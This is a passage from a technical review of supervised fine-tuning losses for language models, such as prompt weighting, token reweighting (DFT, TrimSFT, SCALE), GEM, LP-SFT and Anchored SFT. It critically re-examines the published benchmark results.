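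They put this down to overfitting. After training on LIMA's 1,030 examples, the model trained with instruction modelling had a higher loss on the training responses than the ordinary model (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on responses from Tülu 2 (1.17 against 1.32). On all seven datasets, its answers to training prompts also overlapped less with the reference answers. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT protected the conventional scores but almost eliminated the model's ability to follow instructions, cutting its win rate on a harder version of AlpacaEval from 2.58% to 0.06%.

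Shi and colleagues do not propose instruction modelling as a replacement for ordinary fine-tuning. They agree with Huerta-Enochian and Ko that it is worth trying on data with short responses. Large modern SFT sets full of long reasoning traces mostly have long responses, so counting the prompt there would probably change little.

### Separate weights for prompt and response

A broader claim comes from Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. Their method, weighted instruction tuning, gives all prompt tokens one weight, λₚ, and all response tokens another, λᵣ. If P is the sum of log p over the prompt tokens in the dataset, R is the same sum over the response tokens, and N is the number of tokens whose weight is not zero, the loss is

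L = −(λₚP + λᵣR) / N

Ordinary masking sets the prompt weight λₚ to 0 and the response weight λᵣ to 1. Setting both to 1 counts prompt and response tokens equally. Giving different response tokens different weights is a separate idea.

The team tried the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for both loss weights, leaving out the case where both are zero, which gave 35 settings. They applied each setting to 15 pairs of a model and a dataset, training 525 models in all. The five base models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the datasets were LIMA, a cleaned Alpaca and 150,000 examples from Tülu 2. Each model's score was its average on five benchmarks: MMLU, AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and IFEval (whose instructions a program can check).

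Ordinary masking was not the best of the 35 settings for any of the 15 pairs. The best setting scored an average of 6.55% higher. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a prompt weight between 0 and 0.5 and a response weight between 0.5 and 1.

Some of their other results suggest that prompt tokens can be useful for training. Models trained only on the prompts in the Tülu 2 sample, with a response weight of zero, outperformed their base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. Ordinary masking, which leaves prompt tokens out of the loss, made the training prompts less probable than they were under the base model. Lower response weights made models less sensitive to small changes in a prompt, such as spelling errors.

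### How much of the 6.55% is real?

One of the published percentages is wrong. For Gemma-2-2B on the cleaned Alpaca data, Chatterjee and colleagues give scores of 48.85 and 50.87 but a gain of 1.04%, and those scores imply 4.14%. Recomputing all 15 gains from the scores gives this:

| Base model | Tülu 2 sample | Cleaned Alpaca | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.5% | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
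| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.6% | 20.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.9% | 13.8% | 11.1% |

The average is 6.76%, slightly higher than the published figure, but the median is only 2.61%. Six of the 15 pairs account for 85% of the total.

The larger problem is that, for each pair, the team picked the best of 35 settings on the same five benchmarks they then used to report the gain, and they trained each setting only once. If all 35 settings were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best would still beat ordinary masking by about 2.1 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation of 0.6 points would be enough to produce the median gain of 1.23 points, but not the gains of 5 to 11 points for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Those larger gains may be real, or the single run with ordinary masking may have gone badly. Repeated runs would show which.

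The finding that ordinary masking never came first is weak evidence too. If every setting were equally likely to win, any given one would win none of the 15 pairs about 65% of the time.

Counting each benchmark separately gives 75 cases instead of 15. If we compare how often each kind of setting won with its share of the 35 settings, the results look rather different from the paper's own summary.

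| Weights | Share of the 35 settings | Share of the 75 best results |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt weight 0 | 14% | about 43% |
| Prompt weight 0 to 0.6 | 66% | 81% |
| Response weight 0.4 to 1 | 69% | 73% |
| Response weight 1 | 17% | 24% |

Chatterjee and colleagues stress that a non-zero prompt weight was best in more than half of the cases, but 30 of the 35 settings have one, so chance would give about 86%. Masking the prompt was best three times as often as chance would predict, which gives some support to the usual practice. Moderate-to-high response weights were best only slightly more often than chance would predict. On IFEval, however, response weights below 0.4 were best in 9 of 15 cases, when chance would give about five, so counting the prompt may help a model follow precise instructions.

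It makes sense that the response weight had so little effect. When the prompt weight is zero, changing the response weight only multiplies the whole loss by a constant, and AdamW, if the team used it as most do, largely cancels that out. The same goes for any two settings with the same ratio of weights, such as 0.2 and 0.4 compared with 0.4 and 0.8. The 35 settings contain only 21 different ratios. For Mistral-7B on the Tülu 2 sample, the best setting had a prompt weight of zero, so its loss was ordinary masking scaled down, yet it scored 64.69 against 63.69 for ordinary masking. A one-point difference between two nearly equivalent losses suggests that many of the smaller gains are noise.

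The team also trained all 525 models further with DPO, a form of preference optimisation. The average gain was 8.01% when the best setting was picked again after DPO, and 2.44% when the setting that had won before DPO was kept. The second figure is fairer because the setting was chosen using different scores from those used to measure the gain, although the two sets of scores are only partly independent, since they come from the same benchmarks. Its baseline also includes some poor runs. For example, DPO cut the score of the Llama-3-8B model trained on LIMA with ordinary masking from 45.48 to 28.94, so almost any alternative would show a gain over it.

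A developer who cannot do 35 training runs needs to know how much a single fixed setting would gain. Chatterjee and colleagues do not report this, and they say that no one pair of weights is best across models and datasets. They could estimate it from their existing runs by choosing the setting with the best average on four of the base models, measuring its gain on the fifth, and repeating this with each model held out in turn. No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026, and the 2026 SFT recipes from Nvidia and the Mellum 2 team still set the prompt's weight to zero.

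## Should every response token count equally?

With the prompt masked, ordinary SFT gives every response token the same weight, but the negative log-likelihood (NLL) still pushes hardest on the least likely ones. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, the third token receives 62% of the total push. That helps if the token is a fact the model doesn't know, but not if it is a mistake or interchangeable wording. Token reweighting multiplies each token's loss by its own weight, and the methods differ mainly in how they try to distinguish these cases.

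### Dynamic fine-tuning

The simplest rule makes a token's weight equal to its probability. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at this rule by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model samples a response y to a prompt x, the response earns a reward r(y), and training moves the model's parameters in the direction r(y) ∇log π(y|x). Here π(y|x) is the probability of the whole response, and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The policy gradient is the average of r(y) ∇log π(y|x) over the model's own samples.

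SFT involves no sampling. It moves the parameters along ∇log π(y\*|x), where y\* is the demonstrated response. The same direction can still take the form of an average over samples:

∇log π(y\*|x) = Σ_y π(y|x) × (1[y = y\*] / π(y|x)) × ∇log π(y|x)

The indicator 1[y = y\*] is 1 if the sample matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. Only the y = y\* term of the sum is nonzero, and its two factors of π cancel. Seen as a policy gradient, SFT has a reward of 1 for an exact match, no reward for anything else, and an extra weight of 1/π(y|x). Wu and colleagues blame this weight for SFT's poor generalisation, because it grows without limit as the demonstration becomes less likely. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by π to cancel the weight.

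The probability of a whole response is too small to be a usable weight, so DFT works token by token:

L = −(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + wₙ log pₙ), with wₜ = pₜ

The program treats each weight as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the push on the demonstrated token's logit is p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. In the three-token example, the pushes change from 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 to 0.09, 0.25 and 0.0099. The least likely token's share of the total drops from 62% to 3%, and the middle token's share rises to 71%.

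The derivation is a weaker argument for DFT than it looks, so the case for DFT has to come from experiments. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that the factor 1/π does not make SFT's gradient unbounded. The weight is huge only when the model rarely samples the demonstration, and the two effects cancel exactly. DFT also departs from the derivation by weighting each token separately. When Wu and colleagues tested the version that follows the derivation, with one weight for the whole response, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, scored 15.75 on maths tests, compared with 15.92 before training.

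In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained five base models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of maths problems. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five maths tests and 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Base model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
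| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT added about 2 points and DFT nearly 16. On olympiad problems, SFT lowered the model's score from 15.88 to 12.63, while DFT raised it to 27.08. Results on code were similar. After training on 10,000 highly rated responses, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 62.2 to 54.9 with SFT and rose to 67.7 with DFT.

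Wu and colleagues also found that SFT had mostly raised the lowest probabilities among the training tokens, while DFT had pushed probabilities towards both extremes. The tokens DFT left with very low probabilities were generally punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". This is consistent with the idea that many unlikely tokens are interchangeable wording, but tokens that state facts can also be unlikely. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

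### When the base model already knows the subject

DFT and ordinary SFT are two points on a scale. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study the family of losses

(1 − pᵃ) / a

for a token of probability p. As a approaches 0, this becomes −log p, the usual loss. At a = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. The push on the demonstrated token's logit is pᵃ(1 − p), and it is greatest where p = a/(a + 1).

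| a | Loss | Probability with the greatest push | Push at p = 0.9 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (NLL) | −log p | near 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2(1 − √p) | 0.33 | 0.095 | 0.35 | 0.099 |
| 1 (DFT) | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | (1 − p¹⁰)/10 | 0.91 | 0.035 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |

They hypothesise that the best value of a depends on how much the base model already knows. As a rough measure of this, they took the average probability that the base model gave to the tokens of the training responses. For maths, it was 0.81 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 with LLaMA-3.1-8B. It was about 0.5 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for figfont puzzles, which use text drawn with typed characters.

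The results followed this order. On maths, a = 1 beat NLL on all four models, by 4 to 16 points. On ten medical tests, the two losses were within about two points of each other on average. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% after training with NLL and none after training with a = 1. Training with a = 1 also made its answers less similar to the correct ones, lowering their text-similarity score from 45 to 10. When nearly every training token has a probability around 0.01, a = 1 produces almost no gradient for any of them, and the few tokens the model already rated as likely probably dominate the update.

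The tests that changed only the model are more convincing, because maths, medicine and puzzles differ in more than how familiar they are. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the same general instruction data and compared their answers in pairs on AlpacaEval 2. NLL did better with the smallest model and a = 1 with the largest. On maths, the advantage of a = 1 widened as the models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers also proved a theorem that predicts the reversal, but only in a simplified setting and only for the rate of improvement at the first instant of training.

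On maths, the least likely tenth of the tokens largely accounted for NLL's poor result with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and training on only the most likely tenth beat training on all of them. A crude rule that kept NLL but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2 scored 32.04 on this model, compared with 32.75 for a = 1 and 17.00 for plain NLL. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same rule beat a = 1. The ProFit method uses the same idea, giving a weight of 1 to tokens above a probability threshold and 0 to the rest.

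Whether DFT beats SFT also depends on the amount of data. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated school-level arithmetic problems and set their difficulty by the number of operations. DFT could beat SFT when the problems were too hard for the number of examples available. As the training set grew, DFT stopped improving before SFT did, and SFT overtook it. This makes sense if the model at first gives the steps of a hard solution low probability, since DFT does little to teach such steps however many examples there are.

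### Judging a token by its context

The text around an unlikely token can give a clue to why it was unlikely, which its probability alone cannot show. In *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a 70-billion-parameter model over biomedical articles and separated unlikely tokens that were scattered from those that came in long runs. Names of biomedical entities made up 12.5% of the scattered tokens and 60.9% of those in runs. In maths solutions, the two shares were almost equal, at 3.0% and 3.2%.

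They then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on biomedical data and asked it whether a chemical would raise a gene's activity, lower it or leave it unchanged. The model was right 40% of the time before this training, 56% after SFT and only 49% after DFT. Their own method, balanced fine-tuning, reached 70%. It weights each token by its probability divided by the average probability of the 256 or so tokens around it, up to a maximum of 1. A token of probability 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.11 where its neighbours average 0.87, and 0.5 where they average 0.2. The method also gives more weight to examples that contain a difficult stretch. Each method was trained only once, so these scores do not show how much the results would vary between runs.

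Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) looks instead at the model's uncertainty about the next token. The entropy of a distribution is

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

summed over the tokens v. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is greatest when all tokens are equally likely. As Li, He and colleagues describe it, EAFT computes H over the model's 20 most likely tokens and divides by log 20, which gives a weight between 0 and 1. The aim is to weaken the update where the model is confident of one token and the data demonstrate another, and to keep it strong where the model has no clear preference.

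Two other methods combine entropy or a similar measure with the token's probability. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, propose DEFT, which uses the family of losses above but sets the parameter a separately for each token. The value is the sum of the squared probabilities, ΣP(v)², which is near 0 when the model is uncertain and near 1 when it is confident. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, propose IDFT, which weights each token by p^γ, where γ = exp(−(log p + H)). The quantity log p + H averages zero over tokens that the model samples itself. It is strongly negative for a token much less likely than the model's typical choice, which gives that token a large exponent and a tiny weight.

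Trimmed Logit-Gap SFT, or TrimSFT, compares the demonstrated token with its strongest rival. In *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the logit gap Δ as the demonstrated token's logit minus the highest logit among the others. The weight is

w = exp(−(Δ − m)² / 2τ²)

with m = 1.5 and τ = 0.8 in the main experiments. It peaks when the demonstrated token is about 4.5 times as likely as its closest rival and falls away on both sides, so tokens the model has already mastered also get little weight.

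The cases below show how much the rules differ for a token of probability 0.01. In the first, one other token has the remaining 0.99. In the second, 19 other tokens share it equally.

| Method | Weight | One confident rival | Nineteen equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | p | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EAFT | H / log 20 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| DEFT | pᵃ, with a = ΣP(v)² | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| IDFT | p^γ | almost 0 | almost 0 |
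| TrimSFT | depends on Δ | almost 0 | 0.0004 |

Only EAFT and DEFT treat the two cases very differently. If the continuum in *Beyond Log Likelihood* is right, that should help on unfamiliar material. Wang and colleagues tested this on figfont puzzles, where Qwen2.5-7B solved 47.7% after EAFT, 43.0% after DEFT, none after training with a = 1, and 0.8% after NLL. The NLL figure is suspicious, because Li, Qiu and colleagues got 35.2% with the same loss, model and type of puzzle. Using their figure would shrink EAFT's lead over NLL from 47 points to 12. On maths, EAFT did about as well as NLL on all four models, while DEFT came close to a = 1 or beat it.

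Jia and colleagues tested TrimSFT on six base models, using 20,000 NuminaMath examples. It beat SFT on all six and DFT on five, but its lead over DFT was at most 2.5 points, which could be chance. When they set the peak m to 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 (with τ = 1), the average scores were 32.5, 30.6, 28.4 and 30.0, with no obvious reason for the dip.

In another of their tests, with m = 1, giving full weight to tokens above the peak raised the score on Math500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 62.8 to 66.0. Giving full weight to tokens below the peak cut it to 28.8. Focal loss, an older method from image recognition, did worse still. It increases the emphasis on unlikely tokens by multiplying the NLL by (1 − p)², and it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 14.6 before training to 3.3. Nearly all of TrimSFT's benefit therefore seems to come from giving unlikely tokens low weight, as DFT also does.

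### Can a weight reverse an update?

None of these weights is ever negative, so, as Li, He and colleagues point out, they cannot reverse an update. A weight w multiplies both the upward push on the demonstrated token's logit and the downward pushes on its rivals' logits, so a small w weakens the update and w = 0 removes it. If a demonstration teaches something harmful, reweighting can at best reduce how much of it the model learns.

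The paper acknowledges limits to this argument, which covers only the direct effect of one token's loss on that token's logits. Because all tokens share the model's parameters, training on one can lower the probability of another. Some methods also subtract the loss on tokens they classify as harmful, which does reverse the push.

Their proposed remedy, SCALE, leaves SFT alone and corrects its result afterwards. The first stage is ordinary SFT with LoRA, an adapter that keeps the original weight matrix W frozen and learns a separate change ΔW. The second stage freezes both and adds a gate λ, so that a layer with input h produces

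W h + λ ΔW h

A gate λ of 1 keeps what SFT learned, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. Each adapted matrix has its own small linear function that computes λ from h, so the gate changes from token to token.

The second stage adjusts the gates to lower the entropy of the model's predictions along 20,000 training responses, without using the demonstrated tokens as targets. The reasoning is that greater confidence usually makes the model more accurate when it already favours the right token. It makes predictions worse when the model favours a wrong token, so SCALE depends on a capable base model, much as DFT does.

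On the five maths tests, SCALE scored 37.84 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 15.47 for ordinary LoRA and 32.81 for DFT. It also beat DFT by 6.1 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 1.9 on Qwen3-4B-Base. These are the best results from 42 ranges for λ, chosen using the same tests that provide the scores. Repeating the winning range on the 1.5B model with three random seeds gave 37.83 ± 0.20, compared with 32.31 ± 0.92 for DFT. A lucky seed therefore cannot explain the lead, but SCALE might score lower if the range were chosen without seeing the test answers. On code, the 1.5B model averaged 34.72 with SCALE and 34.71 with TALR, another reweighting method.

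The trained gates do seem to depend on reversal. About 39% of their values were negative when the 1.5B model wrote maths answers, and setting these to zero cut its score from 37.05 to 20.10. The drop may overstate the need for reversal, because the gates were trained to work together and might have ended up with other values if negative ones had never been available. On code, however, removing reversal from one set of gates raised the score by 2.85 points.

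The choice of objective had an even larger effect. When Li, He and colleagues trained the same gates with the usual NLL, the score was 16.17, hardly better than ordinary LoRA, so almost all of the gain depends on training the model to be more confident.

### Are the comparisons fair?

DFT's advantage on maths is easy to reproduce. Five teams have compared NLL with DFT, or with the equivalent loss at a = 1, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using NuminaMath data and similar benchmarks.

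| Study | NLL | DFT or a = 1 | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 18.01 | 31.58 | – |
| Li, Qiu and colleagues | 17.00 | 32.75 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 16.80 | 32.14 | 15.76 |
| Jia and colleagues | 15.47 | 29.30 | – |
| Li, He and colleagues (LoRA) | 15.47 | 32.81 | 14.40 |

However, the teams followed much the same procedure, so they would have reproduced any bias in it. One possible source of bias is the sampling temperature. To sample at temperature T, a program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one concentrates them on the most likely tokens. Wu and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both sampled at 1.0, which makes long solutions hard to get right. If each token has a 1% chance of ruining the solution, a 500-token solution has a 0.7% chance of avoiding such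 an error, compared with 61% if the risk per token is 0.1%.

DFT lowers this risk partly by sharpening the distribution, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the training responses continue some text with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. NLL is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. With a = 1, the average loss is 1 − (0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)), where q is the probability of A, and it is lowest at q = 1. For values of a between 0 and 1, the best distribution is proportional to each token's frequency raised to the power 1/(1 − a), which is the same as sampling from the NLL solution at temperature 1 − a. (Wang and colleagues state a theorem that matching the true frequencies is best for every a. At a = 1, though, matching them costs 0.48 here, and always choosing A costs 0.40.)

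In the ideal case, then, DFT produces a model that behaves like an ordinary SFT model sampled at a lower temperature. Real training stops well short of this, and DFT may also protect the model from bad data, so sharpening may not explain the whole gain. But two results suggest that it explains much of it.

The first is EAFT's. Its weight depends on the model's uncertainty and is the same whichever token appears in the data, so its ideal solution in the example is still 60% and 40%. EAFT is also the only method in the table that doesn't improve on NLL in maths. This result fits the sharpening explanation, but it could also occur if the harmful tokens were mostly ones the model is uncertain about, because EAFT keeps those.

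The second comes from the DFT paper, in which Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write four answers to each of 100,000 problems and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones as training data. Ordinary SFT on these answers scored 23.97, DFT scored 35.43, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored 32.00. The model wrote all the answers itself, so DFT's lead over SFT cannot come from ignoring other people's mistakes or unfamiliar wording. The unlikely tokens in this data were ones the model happened to sample at temperature 1.0, and giving them little weight is close to sampling at a lower temperature.

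Jia and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. On two models, TrimSFT beat SFT on most tests at pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight sampled answers is right. It also matched or beat the other methods when the most common of the eight answers was taken as final. If SFT's only weakness were random slips, voting should remove many of them. But eight votes may be too few when most single answers are wrong. Testing every model at several temperatures would better distinguish the explanations.

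The learning rate is the other main concern. AdamW largely cancels a constant factor in the loss, but reweighting also changes how consistent the gradients are from one batch to the next. AdamW takes larger steps when they are more consistent, so two losses can move a model by different distances at the same learning rate. A rate that suits DFT may be too high for NLL. In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues used the same rate for both losses, 0.00005 for four of the five models, and Jia and colleagues used that rate for every method they trained. It is five times the rate Lambert gives for fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Ordinary SFT also pushed some scores below the base model's, which can be a sign that the steps are too large. A fairer test would tune the rate separately for each loss, using problems kept out of the final tests, which neither main comparison did.

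The learning rate cannot be the full explanation, though. Liu and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with ordinary SFT at a learning rate of 0.00005 and scored between 61.1% and 71.7% on Math500, depending on the data. In the DFT study, the model scored 43.8% on that test after SFT and 64.9% after DFT. Liu and colleagues used different collections of reasoning traces, allowed much longer answers and sampled at temperature 0.6, so the comparison is weak evidence about which loss is better. It does show that better data and a lower sampling temperature can raise this model's score more than DFT did, without changing the loss.

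## Can the loss keep a model's answers varied and close to its starting point?

Reweighting changes how strongly each token affects the model's update, but the data still contain only one answer per prompt, and training on that answer takes probability from all the others. Several newer losses are designed to limit this effect.

### Where the probability goes

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, give a typical case from a worked maths solution. After "Now,", a model gave about a third of its probability to each of "divide", "let" and "we". The solution in the dataset continues with "divide". If the logits were free to move, steps of size 1 with the standard loss would have this effect:

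| | "divide" | "let" | "we" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After 1 step | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| After 10 steps | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The data contain no evidence that "let" or "we" was wrong, but the loss keeps falling until "divide" has all the probability. In a large enough dataset, other solutions would start with "let" and "we", which would keep those words from losing all their probability. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues therefore consider the problem less serious in pretraining than in SFT.

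In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) measured the narrowing with Self-BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much a model's answers to one prompt overlap in wording. They tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca. On short writing instructions, the overlap rose for all six, and for Mistral-12B it went from 12.7 to 44.5. On story continuation, it rose for all but Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training and kept starting to reason before writing. Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, since the quality of Mistral-12B's stories, as scored by another model, rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5.

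### Noise in the input

An early remedy, *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), leaves the loss unchanged and adds random noise during training to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens inside the model. Each entry of the noise is a uniform random number between −1 and 1 multiplied by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of entries in each vector, and α sets the strength. This scaling keeps the Euclidean length of the noise for a whole sequence at about α/√3, however long the text is. The method adds almost no computation to training.

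Adding noise while training LLaMA-2-7B on the Alpaca data raised its win rate against text-davinci-003 from 29.8% to 64.7% and barely changed its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests. The model trained with noise fitted Alpaca's answers less closely but predicted those in another dataset slightly better, which suggests it overfitted less. It also wrote longer answers, which GPT-4, the judge, tends to prefer, but Jain and colleagues argue that length alone cannot explain the gain. The gain was much smaller when they trained an adapter on a compressed copy of the model. At best, the win rate rose from 26.7% to 31.4%, with ChatGPT as judge.

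In a later comparison by Li and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, NEFTune produced answers about as varied as those from ordinary SFT. The average entropy of the model's predictions was 0.43 with NEFTune and 0.42 with ordinary SFT. On HumanEval, the share of programming problems solved by at least one of 100 attempts was 75.6% and 75.5% respectively. NEFTune did well in chat, which Li and colleagues attributed partly to longer answers, and it may improve how answers read.

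### GEM: stop pushing sooner

In the same comparison, Li and colleagues' own method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), raised the entropy to 0.76. For a demonstrated token y, its loss is

L = −log p(y) + Σ q(v) log p(v)

summed over all tokens v. The distribution q is a sharpened copy of the model's own, proportional to p(v)^(1/β) with β = 0.7, and the program treats it as fixed when computing the gradient. The demonstrated token's logit gets an upward push of 1 − q(y), and every other logit a downward push of q(v). Ordinary SFT has the same pushes with p in place of q.

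Once the model favours the demonstrated token, q(y) exceeds p(y), so the push fades sooner. If p(y) is 0.9 and one other token has the rest, the push is 0.04 instead of 0.1. In the "divide" example, ten steps of GEM would leave "let" and "we" with about 0.06 each, twice what SFT would leave.

The "game" is between the model and q, and Li and colleagues prove that it has one solution, which minimises

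KL(p‖d) − γH(p)

where d is the distribution of the data, H is entropy and γ = 1/β − 1, or about 0.43. In other words, GEM matches the data but gives some credit for staying uncertain. Klypa and Cherednichenko found a simpler description, proving that GEM's gradient is that of ordinary cross-entropy computed at temperature β. A model that fitted the data perfectly under GEM would, sampled at temperature 0.7, behave like a perfect SFT model sampled at 1. This makes GEM almost the reverse of DFT, which sharpens the distribution. If the data split 60% to 40% between two tokens, GEM's ideal is about 57% to 43%. Real fine-tuning stops well before the ideal, so Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that GEM reaches a different model from the one a user would get by raising an SFT model's temperature afterwards.

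GEM needs no second network, because the program computes q from logits it already has. On HumanEval it raised success within 100 attempts from 75.5% to 82.5% and left single-attempt success at about 33%. The average drop in score on six standard tests shrank from 1.5 points to 0.3.

Later results are more mixed. In Klypa and Cherednichenko's tests, GEM produced more varied writing than SFT on all six models. Given repeated attempts at maths problems, all three models tested solved more Minerva problems with GEM than with SFT, but fewer of the school-level GSM8K problems. Their loss, TOFU, combines GEM with a focal weight that emphasises unlikely tokens. It beat SFT at repeated attempts in all nine comparisons, though one model's single-attempt success on GSM8K fell from 60.1% to 46.8%.

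### LP-SFT: keep the alternatives in proportion

GEM takes no account of which alternatives the base model preferred before training. LP-SFT does. At each position, it takes the base model's ten most likely tokens and removes the demonstrated one if it is among them. It rescales the base model's probabilities for the remaining tokens so that they add up to 1, which gives q̂, and does the same with the current model's probabilities to get p̂. The loss is

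L = −log p(y) + μ KL(q̂‖p̂)

with μ = 1 in the main experiments. Suppose the base model gives the demonstrated token 0.2 and three alternatives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The alternatives' shares of their own total are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. One ordinary step changes these shares to about 46%, 38% and 16%, because the standard loss pushes hardest on the likeliest rivals. The extra term pushes the shares back but leaves the total free, so it does not directly resist learning the demonstrated token.

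For the same reason, the loss cannot guarantee that the alternatives keep their probability. In the "divide" example, the probabilities of "let" and "we" shrink together and their ratio never changes, so the extra term stays at zero.

The case for LP-SFT is therefore empirical. Wang and colleagues had each base model write maths solutions and recorded every alternative token to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%. After tuning the models on general chat data, they measured the share of these tokens whose probability had fallen below 0.1%. The share was 3.7% to 13.3% for SFT, depending on the model, about 70% for DFT, and 0.8% to 1.8% for LP-SFT. The solutions were not in the training data, so LP-SFT probably protects these tokens through the shared weights. Matching the base model's preferences at every training position keeps the whole network closer to its starting point.

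They then tuned Qwen3-14B on a mixture of chat, code and maths and averaged nine scores for maths, code and general knowledge. The base model scored 66.8, SFT 58.6, GEM 57.4 and LP-SFT 65.3. They also trained three small to mid-sized models on each of three datasets separately. LP-SFT had the highest average of the six losses tested in all nine cases, though its lead on Llama-3.1-8B was under a point. Much of LP-SFT's advantage comes from losing less of the base model's ability, and it can also learn less from the new data. Llama-3.1-8B solved 8.6% of the MATH-500 problems before training. After training on NuminaMath, it solved 31.7% with SFT but only 25.4% with LP-SFT.

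Having a penalty at all may matter more than its design. On Qwen3-4B, SFT averaged 53.3 and LP-SFT 58.8. Versions of LP-SFT that kept the demonstrated token in the set, skipped the rescaling, or did both scored between 56.8 and 57.5, so they retained more than 60% of the gain over SFT. Each setting had one training run.

### Anchored SFT: DFT with a KL penalty

DFT, which weights each token by its probability, concentrates on what the model already finds likely, and so can drift a long way from the base model. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty for this drift:

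L = L_DFT + λ KL(p₀‖p)

where p₀ is the frozen base model's distribution, p is the current one, and λ is 0.05. The penalty covers the whole vocabulary at every response position. It pushes each token's logit by λ times the difference between the token's base and current probabilities.

In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) work through a case where λ = 0.1 and the demonstrated token, "table", has a probability of 0.1 in both models.

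| Token | Base model | Current model | DFT push | KL push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.09 |
| "shelf" | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| "floor" | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.12 |

The logit of "shelf" rises although the example demonstrates something else, because the base model thought it likely.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on medical questions with LLaMA-2-7B and on maths with Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are average percentages of correct answers.

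| Loss | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 examples | Maths, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with KL | 31.0 | 31.9 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 26.8 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 30.5 |

The advantage over DFT is large on the small medical set and moderate on maths, where the two tied when the training set had 30,000 examples. (The published maths average for DFT is 26.0, but its five scores average 26.8.) Oddly, a KL penalty did little for SFT. SFT raises the probability of unlikely tokens more strongly than DFT does, so a penalty of the same size should restrain it less, yet the model trained with SFT and the penalty learned almost no medicine.

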